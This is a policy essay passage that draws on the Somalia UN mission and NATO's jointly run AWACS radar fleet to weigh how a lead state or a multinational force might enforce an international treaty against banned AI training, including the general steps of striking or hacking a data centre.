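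The Security Council appointed a commission of inquiry into the attacks on UN personnel, and received its report with the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1994). The commission found that Bir did not effectively control several national contingents, which kept seeking orders from their own governments before carrying out his. It also found that many major operations in support of the UN's mandate were completely outside UN command, even though their consequences affected the whole mission. UN officials at first made ambassadors read the report in a secure room, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Red-Faced United Nations Keeps Lid on Somalia Report*, independent analysts had already reached most of its conclusions.

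Differences in command only partly explain why the first, American-led force did better than the UN force that followed. The first force also had more troops, a narrower task and only five months in which things could go wrong. The Marine Corps Association's *Operation Restore Hope in Somalia* blames UNOSOM II's problems on an overambitious mandate as well as an "exceptionally poor" system of command. The separate American chain of command made both problems worse, because Washington could escalate the war without telling the UN commander whose troops would face the reaction.

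The United States soon announced that its troops would leave by the end of March 1994. Most other Western contingents left at about the same time, and the UN withdrew the rest a year later.

An AI agency could face a civilian version of this problem. Its inspectors might be living beside a data centre while the lead state's cyber unit, under separate orders, secretly sabotages the cooling system. The host would hold the inspectors responsible, even though they might know nothing about the sabotage.

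### NATO's jointly owned aircraft

NATO's fleet of radar aircraft is much closer to a joint force. These Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS) aircraft are converted Boeing 707s with a large rotating radar on top. They can track low-flying aircraft 400 km away and direct friendly fighters. According to NATO's *AWACS*, the fleet has 14 aircraft, which are among the few military assets the alliance itself owns and operates. Sixteen countries take full part in the programme, which has cost them about $13 billion since 1978.

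NATO's radar aircraft are registered in Luxembourg. International law gives every aircraft the nationality of a state, and NATO is not a state, so one of its members had to register them. Luxembourg has no air force, as The National Interest's *It's not a Pancake* points out, which probably made it a reassuring choice. Registering the aircraft gives it no special control over them. A jointly owned data centre could not copy this arrangement, because it would have to be legally based in the country where it stood, and the police there would have real power over it.

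The crews are multinational. A NATO factsheet (2012) lists 16 people on a typical flight, including pilots, a navigator, weapons controllers and a radar technician. The fleet then had 30 crews drawn from 16 countries, and the squadrons now draw on 19. NATO openly divides the senior posts among member states. In 2012, German and American generals alternated as commander of the main base, and a colonel from a particular member state led each wing. Germany and the United States were also the two largest contributors, together paying about two-thirds of the costs, according to The National Interest.

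The main base, which the German government handed over to NATO in March 1982, is at Geilenkirchen in western Germany. There are smaller bases in Türkiye, Greece and Italy, and another site in Norway. In 2012, each of these had about 20 people, who belonged to the NATO unit but came from the host country.

The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who directs all NATO operations, ranks above the fleet's commander. He has always been an American. The US president nominates him, the allies approve, and he also commands American forces in Europe. General Montgomery had the same double role in Somalia, but in NATO it is permanent. It causes less trouble in NATO because the allies share an enemy, staff the headquarters together and have had more than 70 years to get used to it.

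### Three days in 2026 and eight months in 2016

This system can act quickly. On Friday 20 November 2026, three Russian cruise missiles crashed in Poland during an attack on Ukraine. By Monday evening the Supreme Allied Commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, had approved moving an AWACS aircraft to a forward base, and NATO announced the move after representatives of all 32 members had met, according to dpa-AFX's *Nato verstärkt Kontrolle von Polens Luftraum* (2026). By 30 November an aircraft was operating from Šiauliai in Lithuania, according to Cenciotti's *NATO E-3A AWACS Forward Deploys to Lithuania Following Russian Airspace Violations* (2026).

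NATO was much slower when the United States asked for AWACS support against Islamic State. Defence ministers agreed in principle in February 2016, but the first flight did not take place until 20 October. The allies also restricted the aircraft to Turkish or international airspace and did not allow them to direct fighters or coordinate air strikes.

Grynkewich could act quickly in 2026 because he was moving an aircraft within a mission that every ally already supported. In 2016 the allies had to agree on a new mission first. An AI enforcement force could also act quickly if its members agreed in advance what it could do and in which circumstances. If they left this until the first serious breach, having a single commander would save little time.

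### Germany's crews and the war in Libya

Mixed crews raise an obvious question about what happens when one country wants no part in a war. Germany has tested it twice.

In early 2003 German airmen served on NATO flights that protected Turkey during the invasion of Iraq, which the German government opposed. The foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, threatened to withdraw them if Turkey sent large numbers of troops into northern Iraq, as DW's *Germany to End AWACS Missions If Turkey Enters War* (2003) reported. The crews stayed, but the Federal Constitutional Court (2008) later ruled that the government had broken the constitution by not asking parliament, the Bundestag, to approve their part in the flights.

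In March 2011 Germany abstained when the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. It then withdrew 60 to 70 personnel from flights of NATO's AWACS radar aircraft over the Mediterranean, and put four ships with 550 crew back under national command, according to SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011). The defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, said that AWACS flights would support air strikes and so would need the Bundestag's approval, which the government did not want to seek. About a third of the AWACS fleet's personnel were German, according to Pakistan Today's *Germany plans Afghan-Mediterranean AWACS shuffle*.

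The flights went ahead anyway, and AWACS aircraft directed all the alliance's air operations over Libya, giving combat aircraft their orders in real time. Germany helped indirectly when the Bundestag voted 407 to 113 on 25 March to send up to 300 more soldiers for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which freed other NATO crews for Libya (Stars and Stripes, *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya*, 2011). Months earlier, the German government had declined to join the Afghan flights because NATO had said it could manage without Germans. The foreign minister said in a speech that Libya had changed the situation (German Federal Foreign Office, 2011).

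One speaker quoted in *Germany shifts AWACS troops from Libya* (2011) claimed that NATO could not have flown its AWACS over the Mediterranean without this help. That may be an exaggeration, since supporters of the compromise wanted it to look generous. But a rough calculation shows that losing all the Germans would have left NATO with far fewer full crews. If a third of the aircrew were German, spread evenly across crews, each crew of 16 would have lost about five people, and NATO would have had to break up 10 of its 30 crews to fill the gaps in the other 20. Even this assumes that the remaining aircrew had the right mix of skills. If Germans had made up half of the tactical directors, who lead the mission crew, only 15 full crews would have remained.

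Germany therefore kept its own people out of the war but could not stop the aircraft from being used in it. That is a reasonable outcome for both sides, and a multilateral AI body could aim for the same. It would have to train specialists from several countries for every important job. If only the Americans on a multinational shutdown team understood the chips, the team would stop working as soon as Washington recalled them.

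### The replacement aircraft

The fleet is due to retire soon after 2035, and the plan to replace it shows how a lead state's departure can undo a joint project. In November 2023 NATO chose an American aircraft, Boeing's E-7 Wedgetail, without a competition. The United States and six European members planned to buy six of them. In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped the E-7 from its spending plans because of delays, rising costs and doubts that it would survive in a modern war, according to Defense News' *NATO eyes Swedish-Canadian jet for AWACS role in shift away from Boeing* (2026). The United States left the joint purchase in July. The six remaining partners abandoned it in November, the Dutch defence ministry announced, according to The EurAsian Times' *NATO Allies Dump Boeing's E-7 Wedgetail For New European Surveillance Aircraft*.

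The Americans had no veto, so the others could carry on. But they had lost their largest buyer, and the aircraft's future looked doubtful without the US Air Force as a customer. A Dutch minister said the withdrawal showed that it was important to invest in European industry.

The partners agreed on another aircraft fairly quickly. On 7 July 2026 NATO (2026) announced that 11 members would jointly buy GlobalEye, which combines a Swedish radar from Saab with a Canadian business jet. The buyers are all six former E-7 partners plus Canada, Denmark, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden.

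| | Present fleet | Planned fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14 Boeing E-3As | Up to 10 Saab GlobalEyes |
| Countries in the programme | 16 | 11 |
| United States | Member and major funder | Not among the buyers |
| State of the project | In service until about 2035 | Announced, but without a contract in July 2026 |

The purchase and the crewing are still unsettled. On the day of the announcement, Saab said that it had no contract or order and that talks with NATO's procurement agency would now begin (D'Urso, 2026, *NATO Selects Saab GlobalEye to Replace E-3 AWACS Fleet*). Defense News cites a reported price of about €550 million per aircraft, or about €5.5 billion for ten. The head of the Swedish air force told Janes (2026) that Sweden hopes to supply some of the crews, but that the countries must first sign a memorandum on the new force.

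In addition to the joint project, the Netherlands signed a letter of intent in September for its own GlobalEye, which would join three Swedish ones in a shared pool. Crews from both countries could use all four aircraft, and the Dutch would have access from 2028, three years before their own arrives, according to News' *Netherlands, Sweden sign deal on GlobalEye early warning aircraft* (2026).

Unless NATO changes its command structure, an American Supreme Allied Commander would direct aircraft that the United States did not help to buy. Italy, Greece and Türkiye, which host the current forward bases, are not among the buyers either. The United States may also keep some influence through export licences for the parts that American companies will supply.

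The buyers of an AI facility would find an American exit harder to recover from than NATO's members did. NATO's members could turn to Saab, which already had a suitable product, but partners that lost access to American AI chips, on which even EuroHPC depends, would have no comparable alternative.

### What a strike or a cyber operation would need

MIRI's draft treaty leaves its "Protective Actions" to individual states, and the practical demands of an attack help explain why. Suppose a treaty body finds that a country is training a banned model and refuses to admit inspectors. An air strike on the data centre would involve the following work.

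1. Intelligence officers confirm which building holds the chips and whether the training run is still going on. Satellites can show cooling equipment and power lines, but it usually takes an informant or intercepted messages to learn what the chips are doing.
2. Military lawyers decide whether the site is a lawful target. The laws of war protect civilian objects, and a data centre may serve banks and hospitals as well as the banned project.
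3. The attacking government approves the operation. In some countries, such as Germany, parliament must agree too.
4. Planners choose what to hit. Destroying the transformers or the cooling system would probably kill fewer people, but the chips and the saved copies of the model would survive. Destroying the chips means bombing halls where technicians work.
5. Aircraft or missiles reach the site. They may need refuelling planes, radar aircraft, electronic jamming, nearby bases and permission to cross other countries.
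6. Analysts assess the damage while other forces prepare for retaliation.

Few states could do all of this far from home. The American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 used more than 125 aircraft, including seven stealth bombers, and only the United States had bombs that could reach the deepest plant. An ordinary data centre is above ground and much easier to destroy, so several countries could hit an undefended one nearby. A site deep inside a large, well-defended country would be harder to hit.

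A cyber operation needs fewer people but more preparation. Operators have to get into the data centre's network and study its control systems, often for months, before anyone orders an attack. States also guard their methods closely, because a target that has seen a method can usually block it.

NATO, which has no offensive cyber weapons of its own, has adapted to this secrecy. A commander asks the allies for a result, such as disabling a radar station, and a member that agrees uses its own operators and keeps its methods secret. An AI enforcement force would probably work the same way, so the mixed crews of the AWACS fleet are a poor model for its cyber units. Other members could decide what they wanted done but would not see how the lead state did it, or what else it did while inside the network.

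A cyber attack may also achieve little. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran replaced, and it infected computers in many other countries. If an attack only shut a data centre down, the engineers could repair the system and restart the training run from the last checkpoint. A public vote to authorise the attack would warn them, and they could disconnect the network before it began.

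### The case for a lead state

The United States, and to a lesser extent China, already has the satellites, aircraft and cyber units that enforcement would require, and the people who operate them have trained together. An international body would need many years and a great deal of money to build the equivalent. The history of Article 43 of the UN Charter suggests that the major powers might never agree on the size of such a force.

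A single chain of command would also avoid the confusion of Mogadishu, where soldiers in the same city did not know each other's plans. If an American-led force bombed the wrong building, it would be clear which government was responsible. After the October raid in Somalia, by contrast, American politicians blamed the UN for an operation that American officers had planned and commanded.

The speed of a force led by one state is an advantage against some breaches but not others. A large training run takes weeks or months, so a council with reliable evidence could usually spend several days on a decision. Someone could copy a finished model before any army arrived, so even a fast force could arrive too late. A lead state's readiness would matter most in cases between these two, for example when a government had expelled the inspectors and was about to move its chips to a hidden site.

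Requiring a collective decision also may not stop a state from acting alone. Cenciotti reports that two Polish ministers said Warsaw would send troops to a Baltic state under attack without waiting for NATO to invoke its mutual defence clause. A state that thought a rival was days away from superintelligence would probably be just as unwilling to wait. Giving such a state a recognised role, with agreed limits, may be better than leaving it to improvise.

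### The case against a lead state

A lead state will not enforce the rules against itself, so an American-led force would not act against the United States, which has most of the known AI computing power. Attacking data centres in China would risk war with a nuclear power. The likely targets would therefore be in the remaining countries, which have the least computing power and had the least say in the rules.

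The lead state would also have commercial reasons to enforce the rules selectively. Its companies could gain customers if it bombed a foreign competitor's data centre. Even a justified attack would therefore look suspicious, particularly if the evidence came from the state's own intelligence services.

Aims can also grow during an operation. The American-led command in Korea set out to repel an invasion and within months was trying to occupy the North. In Libya in 2011, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the bombing continued until rebels had overthrown the government. Russia's ambassador cited Libya that October, when Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria. Governments that feel a lead state has misused one mandate may refuse the next, so an AI council might be able to authorise such an operation only once.

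Supporters of a lead state can fairly reply that the realistic alternatives would also enforce selectively. Any of the five permanent members can veto Security Council action against itself, and the United States and China could each block a finding under MIRI's draft. Partial enforcement might still deter a small country or a company looking for somewhere to train a banned model, which would benefit everyone.

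There is a fairly strong case for having a lead state carry out an attack, but a much weaker one for letting it decide that an attack is needed. The two jobs can be partly separated. A joint fleet or satellite network with mixed crews, like NATO's, could gather evidence that did not depend on one government. The council could then name the site, the permitted methods and an end date, none of which the Security Council specified for Korea. The lead state would still control the weapons and could ignore these limits, but it would then find it harder to claim that it was acting for everyone else.
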